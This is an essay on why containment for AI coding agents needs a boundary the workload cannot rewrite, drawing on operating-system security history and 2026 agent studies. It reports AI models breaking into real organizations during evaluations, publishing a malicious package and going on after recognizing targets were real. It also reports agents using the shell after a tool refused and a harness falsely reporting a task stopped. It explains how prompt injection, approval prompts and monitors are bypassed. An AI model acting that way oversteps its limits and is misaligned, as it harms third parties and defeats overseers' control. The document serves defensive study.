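# Why containment controls must be enforced by a boundary the workload cannot rewrite

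## Processes, privileges and policies

A containment control limits what a running program can read, change or contact. Operating systems, web browsers and cloud services have relied on such controls for decades, and developers now put them around AI agents, which write and run code with little supervision. The workload is the controlled program and every process it starts. A written instruction not to open a folder works only if the workload follows it, but the operating system can refuse access whether or not the workload cooperates, as long as the workload cannot alter the part of the system that refuses. The boundary separates what the workload can alter from the mechanism that checks its actions. Its position depends on how computers run programs and on whose authority those programs run.

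### Processes and private memory

A program is a file of instructions on a disk. When someone types its name into a terminal or clicks its icon, the operating system loads the instructions into memory and starts executing them. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a chapter of an operating systems textbook, calls this running program a process. One program can run as several processes at once.

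Web browsers, compilers and text editors run as processes, but the kernel does not. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system. It starts when the machine boots, keeps full control of the hardware until shutdown, and carries out every program's requests for files, memory and network access.

Each process has its own private memory. The processor translates every memory address a process uses, following a table that the kernel sets up for that process. The same address can therefore lead to different physical memory in two processes, and a process has no address for memory the kernel has not given it. *Kernel 2*, a set of Harvard CS 61 course notes, states the goal as process isolation, meaning that processes may affect one another only through channels that the operating system's policy permits, such as files or memory they have explicitly agreed to share. Apple's Macintosh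 computers did not keep processes' memory apart until Mac OS X, and a single program that wrote to the wrong address could crash the entire computer.

These boundaries separate processes from one another. All the code inside a single process, including any libraries the program has loaded, ordinarily shares one memory space.

### User mode, kernel mode and the system call

The kernel and the processes are both software, and a process with the kernel's powers could undo the isolation, so the processor has to tell them apart. On x86-64 chips, common in laptops and servers, a register holds a privilege level, which is 0 for the kernel and 3 for ordinary processes. Instructions that could take over the machine work at level 0 and cause a fault at level 3. Code can give up privilege, but any direct attempt to gain it also causes a fault. Level 0 is usually called kernel mode, and level 3 user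 mode.

*Mechanism* (2019), another chapter of the same textbook, shows why this matters with the example of an operating system that checks permissions before opening a file but also lets any process send commands straight to the disk. A process could then bypass the check and read or overwrite the entire disk, which would make the file permissions worthless. User mode therefore prohibits direct disk commands. If a process tries one, the processor raises an exception and the kernel will probably kill the process.

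A process still needs files and network connections, which it requests from the kernel through system calls. To make a call, the program puts a number identifying the service in an agreed place, along with details such as a file's name, and executes a special trap instruction. In one step, the processor saves the program's place, switches to kernel mode and jumps to a kernel routine. That routine checks the number and the details, then either does the work or returns an error. Another special instruction switches the processor back to user mode, and the program continues.

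A program making a system call cannot choose where in the kernel execution starts. The kernel registers the entry points with the hardware at startup, and the instruction for registering them works only in kernel mode. As *Mechanism* notes, a program that could choose its own entry point could jump into the file-access code just after the permission check. The kernel must also check the arguments that a program passes in. Otherwise, a program could ask the kernel to write out data from an address in the kernel's own memory, and so read the memory of any other process. Most operating systems offer a few hundred system calls. A process needs one to open a file, start another process or make a network connection, so the system call is a natural place to block these actions.

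Processor time shows, on a small scale, what hardware support adds. Early Macintosh systems and the Xerox Alto relied on each process to hand back the processor periodically. This control was advisory, meaning that it worked only while the program cooperated. A program accidentally stuck in an endless loop defeated it, and the user had to reboot. The remedy is a timer that a process in user mode cannot switch off. The kernel starts the timer at boot, and every few milliseconds it interrupts whatever is running so that a kernel routine can take over.

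### Accounts, child processes and root

On Linux and similar systems, the kernel mainly uses the user account to decide whether to grant a request. Each process carries numeric user and group IDs, and according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, the kernel uses these to determine what the process may access. The check does not depend on the program's purpose, so a game, a spreadsheet and a build script that one person starts can normally all open that person's private files.

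A process also passes its rights to the processes it creates. The fork system call creates a child process by duplicating the caller. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, parent and child then have separate memory. But the child receives copies of the parent's user and group IDs, and of its open file descriptors, the handles through which a process uses files it has already opened. The child can then call execve, which, according to the manual's *execve(2)* page, replaces the program it is running with a new one. Unless the new program is specially marked to run with another account's authority, it has the same rights as the old one.

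On traditional Unix systems, a process whose effective user ID is 0 (root, or the superuser) bypasses all kernel permission checks. Linux has since divided root's power into separate units, which the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page lists. One lets a process read and write the memory of other processes, another lets it administer the firewall, and a third lets it load modules into the kernel.

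A root process still runs in user mode and makes system calls, but the kernel allows nearly all of them. The practical difference between root and kernel mode can be small, because a process with permission to load a kernel module can add code that runs in kernel mode, where it could change the checks themselves. Whether a rule applied by the kernel can contain a workload therefore depends largely on whether the workload runs as root.

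### Virtual machines

A virtual machine repeats this arrangement one level down. A hypervisor is software that sits beneath one or more kernels, gives each a virtual machine, and controls that machine's memory and devices. The system inside the virtual machine is the guest, and the system that runs the virtual machine is the host. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware, while others run on top of a conventional operating system. In *Safeguards for Securing Virtualized Servers*, a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, Chandramouli, Feldman and Witte (2018) compare a hypervisor, which isolates virtual machines, to an operating system, which isolates the processes on a server.

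The guest has its own kernel, system calls and root account. Root in the guest can rewrite the guest's kernel but gains no authority over the host by doing so, because the hypervisor supplies the guest's memory, disk and network card and can withhold them. A flaw in the hypervisor could give the guest's root some authority over the host, as could carelessly sharing the host's folders with the guest.

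### Policy and mechanism

A containment control consists of a policy, which is the set of rules for what the workload may do, and a mechanism that applies those rules. Operating system designers have long kept the two separate. *The Abstraction* distinguishes them as "how" and "which" questions. How the system switches from one process to another is a matter of mechanism, and which process should run next is a matter of policy. For files, the policy is the owner and permission settings recorded with each file, and the mechanism is the kernel code that compares those settings with a process's IDs.

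Separating the rules from the kernel that enforces them lets an administrator change the rules without rewriting the kernel, but it means that both need protection. For example, a developer might remove write permission from one of their own files to keep a program from changing it. If the program runs under the developer's account, it can ordinarily restore that permission, and the kernel, working correctly, will then let it change the file.

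### An AI coding agent as a workload

In an AI coding agent, the language model chooses the actions, and the harness, the software around the model, carries them out. The model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness turns the model's outputs into tool calls and commands.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the harness, which they call the agent runtime. It assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored memory and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or the harness reaches a step limit. The study concerns OpenClaw-style agents, general assistants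 that users extend with third-party add-ons. Coding agents such as Claude Code follow the same pattern, with access to the file system and to a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

The workload consists of the model's actions and all the code that runs on the model's behalf. Shell access makes it large. The model may propose a single line, such as a command to run a project's tests. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the test runner may start a compiler, a database and several scripts that nobody has read. By default, each of these processes inherits the developer's user ID.

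Pirch and colleagues liken the model to an untrusted user and the harness to a kernel. The comparison helps show where checks could go, but playing a kernel's role does not give a harness a kernel's hardware protection. A harness is typically an ordinary user-mode process, and the commands it launches often run under the same account. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code controlling file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing inputs.

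Many developers add no further containment. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can reach. The respondents came from a professional network, a startup community and a university course, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal.

### Why a workload may act against its policy

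Some code is malicious from the start. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills, which are third-party add-ons for agents. A coding agent faces the same risk whenever it installs a software package. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker who has registered one of those names can supply malware under it.

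In other cases an outsider takes over a workload that began as harmless. This usually means exploiting a bug in conventional software, but language models can also be redirected by text, which is called prompt injection. The harness puts its own instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one list of messages, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. A sentence planted in a web page or a code comment can therefore act as an instruction, and the harness will run the resulting commands with the same rights as any others.

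A workload may also break its rules by pursuing its task too persistently, even with no attacker involved. For example, an agent whose tests fail because it lacks access to a server might search the disk for a working password. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system left its sandbox and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The controls on the system's outgoing traffic had vulnerabilities and failed to stop it.

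The cause of misbehavior matters a great deal for fixing the problem but much less for designing a containment control. Prasakis assumes that the agent is an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever made it hostile. Operating systems treat misbehaving processes similarly. When a process tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, the kernel usually terminates it, whether the cause was malice or a bug.

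### One agent, three rules

Consider a developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop. The agent works in one project folder, under three rules:

- **R1:** write only in the project folder.
- **R2:** never read the user's credentials folder, which holds passwords and access keys.
- **R3:** contact only one package registry, a server that distributes software libraries.

The developer asks the agent to repair a failing test, and the model proposes installing a missing library. The harness starts a shell, which starts an installer. The installer downloads the library from the registry, as R3 permits, and then runs a setup script that came with it. The script, which the model has never read, runs under the developer's account.

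Suppose the script tries to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder, copy an access key and send it to an unfamiliar server. On a typical laptop, the kernel's ordinary checks would stop none of this. The developer's account can write to the file and read the key, and ordinary accounts can open outgoing connections. The script would break all three rules without any system call failing, because nobody has yet expressed the rules in a form the kernel applies.

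They can be implemented in several places. R1 could be a sentence in the model's instructions, a line in the harness's settings file, a restriction that the kernel applies to the harness and all its descendants, or a decision about which folders to share with a virtual machine. R3 could be a setting that relies on programs to send their traffic through a filter, or a rule on a separate machine that all traffic must pass through.

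For any of these, we have to ask where the rule is stored, what checks it, and who can change the rule or the checker. For instance, if R2 is a line in the harness's settings file, can the setup script edit that file? And when the script opens an access key with its own system call, can the harness check that call?

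## Controls that advise and controls that bind

The same doubts about the settings file and the setup script arise for any containment control. A workload can defeat a control in three ways without breaking anything, and each gives a test:

1. Can the workload change the rule, or the code that applies it?
2. Can it skip the check, by reaching the same file or server along a route that the check does not cover?
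3. Can it feed the check false inputs, so that a sound rule gives the wrong answer?

If the answer to any of these is yes, and the workload needs only authority it already holds, the control is advisory. If every answer is no, the control is enforced, barring a fault in the mechanism. For example, a workload that exploits a kernel bug has broken an enforced control, and the remedy is to fix the bug. There is no bug to fix when a workload edits a settings file it has permission to edit.

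A control is advisory if the workload could ignore it, even if it never does. Most programs on the early Macintosh handed back the processor when they should, but the arrangement was still advisory because a program could keep it.

Whether a control binds or advises also depends on how much authority the workload has. Suppose the developer from the earlier example sets up a firewall in the laptop's kernel that blocks all outgoing connections except those to the package registry. An ordinary process cannot alter the firewall's rules, and all its connections go through the kernel, so the firewall binds it. If the developer runs the agent as root, the agent can delete the rules, so the firewall only advises it. An account that can become root without a password counts as root for this purpose.

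Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a guest virtual machine, has controls of both kinds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six main isolation mechanisms for it. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still bind the agent if it became root in the guest. The other four operate inside the guest, so they bind the agent only while it lacks root there.

### Four versions of one rule

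The simplest form of the developer's rule R2, never to read the credentials folder, is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places at the start of the model's input. The sentence may well influence what the model proposes, but it has no effect on the setup script, an ordinary program that never receives the prompt. A prompt injection can also contradict the rule or misdescribe the facts to the model, for instance by calling the folder dummy test data. The OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep similar security guidance in text files. The researchers class this guidance as suggestion because later text can override it.

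A harness can instead put the rule in code. Its file-reading tool might compare every requested path with a list and refuse anything in the credentials folder. Text in a web page can't change the result of that comparison, so this is a firmer check than a prompt. But it covers only one tool. If the agent also has a shell, a shell command can read the same file, because it runs under the developer's account, which has access to that file.

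Most programs open files by calling a library function, which then makes the system call. A developer can replace that function with a wrapper that checks the path before calling the original, and any program that uses the function will get the check. However, the wrapper shares memory with the program it checks, so the program can put the original function back. The program can also make the system call itself, and a program in another language may never load the library. Proxy settings, which direct programs to send their web traffic through a filter, also work only if the programs follow them.

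With an approval prompt, the harness displays a proposed command and waits for the user to accept or reject it. The workload can't rewrite the user's judgment, but it supplies most of the evidence. The user sees a command the model wrote, often with the model's explanation of why it is necessary. Even accurate text can be uninformative, since a user who reads "run the tests" learns almost nothing about what the tests will do.

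Users also skip the check by approving commands in advance. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had created a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because an interpreter will run any script the agent gives it.

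### What happens after a tool call passes

A check on a tool call happens at one moment. In the developer's example, the harness can inspect the install command before it starts the shell, but the installer and the setup script then make their own system calls directly to the kernel. The harness typically gets back only the command's printed output and a number indicating success or failure.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing restrictions in the operating system mainly because an application can intercept a tool call and its arguments but cannot observe or control the subprocess that follows. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a restricted one. Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA also warns that many agents sandbox only shell commands,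 while add-on servers and scripts triggered by certain events start outside the sandbox.

The harness can inspect commands more carefully, which helps up to a point. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents as well as the command. It can do this because the script appears in the record of the agent's tool calls. A setup script inside a downloaded package does not appear there, and the default rules let the agent install packages the project already lists.

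A harness's record of its running processes may be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three coding agents could stop a background task. Codex CLI stopped it cleanly. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping tasks, and the process ID it listed belonged to a wrapper shell instead of the task itself.

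### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the only control on its models' internet access was a statement in the prompt. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, no layer blocked outgoing traffic, and neither company knew this.

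Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorized access to the systems of a real organization. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counts three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
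- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

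The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of the disclosure had not noticed the intrusions.

The Claude models used an open connection, so they did not need to escape. A model that respected every technical limit it met would have had the same access. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken through a working boundary, whose designers had assumed that a service inside it had no exploitable flaw.

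The prompt was also poor advice. A statement that there is no internet access describes the environment without forbidding anything. When it is false, it can mislead even a cooperative model, which then has a reason to treat every server it reaches as part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to name what is in and out of scope. The company also acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Evaluators must now confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

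Anthropic's first account relied heavily on the false statement to explain what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) retreats from that view. Researchers showed the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly reasoned that the evidence pointed to real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

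The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous notice that it was dealing with a live public server stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, so the false statement led to the mistake but does not explain why it lasted as long as it did.

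The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

### Where agents put their checks

Anthropic's case involved one set of evaluations, while *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026) looks at coding agents more generally. Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, networking and identity, and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Only 11 had carried over with essentially the same behavior. Another 65 were missing, including privilege separation, resource limits and logs that the logged program cannot alter. In 26 cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypasses. The remaining 14 worked differently enough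 that the usual reasoning about them fails.

The title is a metaphor, because ring 0 is kernel mode and coding agents run in user mode. Li and colleagues mean that an agent has no second, less privileged level inside it, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

Most of the 116 verdicts are based on analysis of documentation and design. To test 25 of them, the researchers ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model and running in containers without internet access. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, so any refusal had to come from the harness. In other runs the tool calls came from the real model, with five runs per condition. Sixteen verdicts held, seven became more precise and two changed from missing to partly present.

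The central finding was that access checks were built into individual tools. With approvals switched off, an action that one tool refused could still go through another, and this happened in ordinary runs with no attacker. None of the three harnesses stopped a shell command from contacting an internal server. In tests with the real model, Codex CLI's agent contacted the server in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one, and Claude Code's in none. Claude Code's result reflects the model's behavior, since the harness would have allowed the connection.

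In the experiments, a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock. But they accepted a false time returned by a tool in all 15 runs.

These results cover one model and particular product versions, and five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The count of 65 also mixes protections that matter for containment with conveniences such as debuggers. The study focuses on the inside of the agent, but Li and colleagues also audited controls against the classic criteria for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access. Rules in the system prompt failed every criterion, while a sandbox around the whole agent met them all. Codex CLI already uses a kernel-enforced sandbox by default.

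The case study by Pirch and colleagues supports the same conclusion for a different class of agent. They tried 16 attack scenarios on four OpenClaw-style assistants in their default or recommended configurations. Each test started from a clean virtual machine, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent's own report. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all 16 scenarios, NemoClaw failed 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot failed seven each.

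Five of the scenarios tested sandboxing. OpenClaw failed all five, while the three agents with sandboxes failed two of their combined 15 tests. Two other attacks, reading another user's data and sending unauthorized messages, worked on all four agents, none of which had any protection against either. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with two other models, most of the attacks still worked. The differences seem to come mainly from where each agent enforces its rules and much less from which model it uses.

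### What success rates can promise

Advisory controls still prevent a lot of harm. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts worked against three later Claude models in auto mode. However, those attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and their designers had tuned them against Opus 4.7, not the models being tested.

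How well model-level defenses work depends heavily on how the malicious text arrives. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's access keys and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic's model-level defenses check actions against what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the keys out of Claude's reach.

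Human approval is a weak filter. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports stronger evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

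Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier, widely cited figure, that it catches 83% of overeager actions, comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorized. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

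*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions, compared with 17% on a different set of cases. Some of these misses were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the risky actions that reached it.

The third test, false inputs, shaped how Anthropic built the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent has less opportunity to argue for a bad action. Anthropic ran a different set of monitors, which do read a model's reasoning, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. They missed the incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

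Instructions can have large effects too. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could drop to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead of the lighter prompts the company uses to evaluate research models. Both changed together, so the result does not show which one caused the drop.

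An instruction can also become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but stopped in 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

A success rate predicts how often one version of a system will go wrong on cases like those in the test, which helps in comparing products and estimating how many incidents to expect. A large cut in attempts also gives a workload fewer chances to find a flaw in the boundary around it. Some decisions also require judgment. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", deleting the local copies may be fine but deleting the shared ones a disaster, even though the user's credentials permit both.

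A low failure rate doesn't limit what happens when a control fails. Attackers can choose their cases and try again. If attempts were independent, a 0.1% chance of success on each would become nearly 10% over 100 attempts. Failures also accumulate over many runs without an attacker. The six runs in Anthropic's July review were about one in 23,500, yet they reached three real organizations. Rates for a model's behavior also don't cover the other programs in the workload. The setup script in the developer's example contains no model, so measuring how often Claude resists prompt injection doesn't show whether the script will copy the access key.

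## The argument for an outside boundary, premise by premise

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share computers that held secret files. Many of them would also write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought this would require. In 2026, Li and colleagues audited agent controls against the panel's criteria.

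### Hostile users on a shared machine

Until then the Air Force had mainly defended its computers against outsiders, using physical barriers and protected communication lines. Everyone with access held a clearance for the most secret file on the machine, which, as Anderson observes, eliminated the threat from inside only "by definition". Uniform clearance was also expensive, and the panel thought that secure sharing might cut the cost of running classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

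A user who may write programs has already passed the outer barrier. Commercial operating systems did little to stop such a user, because their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental. Teams hired to test these systems had broken into every one they were known to have attacked. A failed attempt would have proved little, since the next team might have found a flaw the last one missed.

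The panel deliberately ignored motive. Anderson uses "malicious user" for both a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee because the defense against them is the same. The defense must limit each program to the files, devices and other programs that an outside authority has approved for the program's user. The limit must also cover the operating system when it acts for that user. Otherwise the user could get the system to access what the user's own program cannot.

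### The reference monitor

The panel's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. We can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

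- It must be tamperproof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

A workload that can alter the monitor can make it approve anything. The monitor also can't block requests that never reach it. Anderson adds that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. If the monitor is too large to examine, nobody can know whether it checks correctly or whether every request reaches it.

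The GCOS III operating system, running on a Honeywell computer, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, even while it was working for a user. GCOS III could not itself serve as the monitor, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several successful break-ins had shown that it could not protect itself.

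Better hardware did not guarantee better protection. The Burroughs 6700 used descriptors, small records that specify which memory a program may use and how. Anderson notes that user programs could reach some of them, which made it very hard to be sure that a hostile programmer had not changed them.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, points out that only one of the three requirements, being small enough to verify, concerns the monitor itself. The other two depend on its surroundings. Rushby imagines clerks with different clearances who work in separate offices and fetch folders from vaults, while a guard in the hallway checks each trip. Even a perfect guard is useless if the offices have connecting doors. The guard would be unnecessary if the corridors led each clerk only to the vaults that clerk may enter. A sandbox designer does much the same by never connecting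 a folder to the virtual machine, so there is no request to check.

Two of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extend Anderson's requirements. One of them, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Shortcuts therefore need scrutiny, because a system that saves time by remembering that a program was allowed to open a file must update the saved result when someone withdraws the permission.

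Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. This is good advice for any software, but it is especially important for protection because mistakes there don't show up in normal use. Users soon notice if a file system loses their files, but everything appears to work if it lets the wrong program read them. Reviewers therefore have to look for such errors by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

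### What applications cannot do alone

By the late 1990s, many developers were adding security to applications without changing the operating system. In *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998), Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency argued that this could not succeed. They divide an application's access check into an enforcer, which intercepts each request, and a decider, which consults the rules. A hostile program can alter either part or the rules, bypass the enforcer, or impersonate the decider and return a false answer.

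These attacks, which Loscocco and colleagues call tampering, bypassing and spoofing, match the three tests for an advisory control. An application can't prevent them by itself, because the operating system determines which other programs can change the application's files or open the protected data directly.

Their analysis of encryption shows how far the dependence goes. Even if a separate hardware device does the encrypting, has no flaws, and keeps its keys safe inside it, hostile software can still modify the application that calls the device so that the call never happens. It can also pose as the device or, once the user has activated the real one, misuse its keys.

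Loscocco and colleagues wanted operating systems to provide mandatory security and a trusted path. Under mandatory security, only an administrator can change the rules, so a program running as an ordinary user cannot loosen them. A trusted path is a channel between the user and trusted software that other software cannot imitate. Mainstream systems in 1998 largely lacked both. The paper's complaints about particular products are now old, but applications still depend on the operating system for these protections.

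### Five steps

The general argument for an outside boundary has five steps:

1. A contained workload may do anything its authority allows.
2. That authority includes altering or avoiding whatever lies within its reach.
3. A control within its reach therefore holds only if the workload leaves it alone.
4. People want containment for the case where the workload does not cooperate.
5. So containment needs a control beyond the workload's reach.

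Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, so a critic has to dispute step 1, 2 or 4, or show that the conclusion requires something impossible.

### Trained models and cleared users

In step 1, "may" means only that nothing stops the workload, however unlikely it is to try. Low measured rates of misbehavior, which are common among well-trained models, therefore don't refute the step.

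Training a model, like clearing a user, is a way of vetting it before granting access. Vetting can fail, and Anderson mentions known cases of espionage by people who held clearances. Vetting a user also reveals little about the programs that run under the user's name. Loscocco and colleagues warned that even a careful person on a single-user machine could let in hostile code by opening what looked like ordinary data. Likewise, training a coding agent reveals little about a setup script that the agent runs from a downloaded package.

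If misbehavior is rare enough and the stakes are low enough, a developer may reasonably decide that containment isn't worth the trouble, but the agent is then uncontained, even if it behaves well.

### What counts as within reach

Step 2 is close to a definition if "reach" means authority, not location. An "outside" boundary is then one outside the workload's authority, wherever it runs. A checker in a separate process is within reach if the workload runs under the same account and can shut the checker down. A firewall on another machine is within reach if the workload holds the administrator's password. A check could even share a process with the code it restricts and still be beyond that code's reach, if something guaranteed that the code contained no instruction able to alter or avoid the check. Systems that verify code before running it are designed to provide this guarantee.

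Li and colleagues conclude that a reliable check must sit outside the model. They rate hooks, which intercept an agent's tool calls, as tamperproof. That rating is fair if we only want to contain the model, because text in the model's input cannot rewrite a hook. But the workload also includes every command that the harness starts. In the same study, all three coding agents could overwrite their own settings files when approvals were off. Li and colleagues did not test whether the harness would adopt the changes, so this is only a possible route to the controls.

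A workload can also reach a resource through a chain of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To answer that, we have to check O'Hara's current permission, whether O'Hara can change that permission, whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change it, and so on. Similarly, a workload that cannot open a folder can still reach it if it can grant itself the right to open it.

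A control within the workload's reach might survive because the workload never discovers it, but under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a mechanism should not depend on the ignorance of attackers. A coding agent that lists files and reads documentation as part of its normal work is also unlikely to stay ignorant of the control for long.

A system could instead let the workload reach the control but record any tampering. The record helps with recovery and may deter a person who fears punishment. However, it reveals a leak only afterward, and Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a clever attacker can undo the traces. The record itself therefore needs protection from the workload.

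### Accidents and persistence

Many failures are accidents that a simple reminder would prevent, and step 4 does not seem to account for them. The Air Force panel was not very worried about accidents. Anderson reports that security professionals informally believed shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than the handling of paper documents did. The person who came across a secret was also usually harmless. An advisory control may be the best choice against such accidents because it requires few resources and can show the user an explanation of the problem.

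Saltzer and Schroeder argue that safeguards against mistakes have little value when someone can bypass them deliberately. They therefore refuse to call such safeguards protection, even though they agree that careful design can make an accidental bypass as unlikely as the designer wants.

AI agents make this distinction harder to apply, because an agent with no hostile purpose may still look for a way around an obstacle. When Li and colleagues ran Gemini CLI five times, the model used the shell to write a file outside the project every time, in four of the runs after the file-writing tool had refused. A control designed to prevent accidental violations assumes that people will rarely hit a gap in it by chance. That assumption fails when an agent responds to a refusal by trying other methods until one works.

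A developer who cares only about slips can reject step 4 and rely on reminders, but then has to be confident that the agent will not persist.

### Who guards the guard

If the control needs protection from the workload, that protection may seem to need its own protection, and so on forever. The kernel protects the harness, a hypervisor protects the kernel, and something would then have to protect the hypervisor.

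The argument doesn't require an endless series of controls, because the control only has to be beyond the workload's reach, not everyone's. A second control is needed to protect the first only if something untrusted can reach the first.

On an ordinary computer, the series ends in hardware. The processor keeps user-mode programs out of the kernel's memory, and no other program has to monitor it. For the rules, the series ends with the operator, the person or organization that decides what the workload may do. The operator can change the rules, but this isn't a defect because the rules exist to carry out the operator's decisions.

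The software that applies the rules sits between the hardware and the operator. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The US Defense Department used this term in its criteria for evaluating secure systems, and Rushby tried to explain in his paper what those criteria required.

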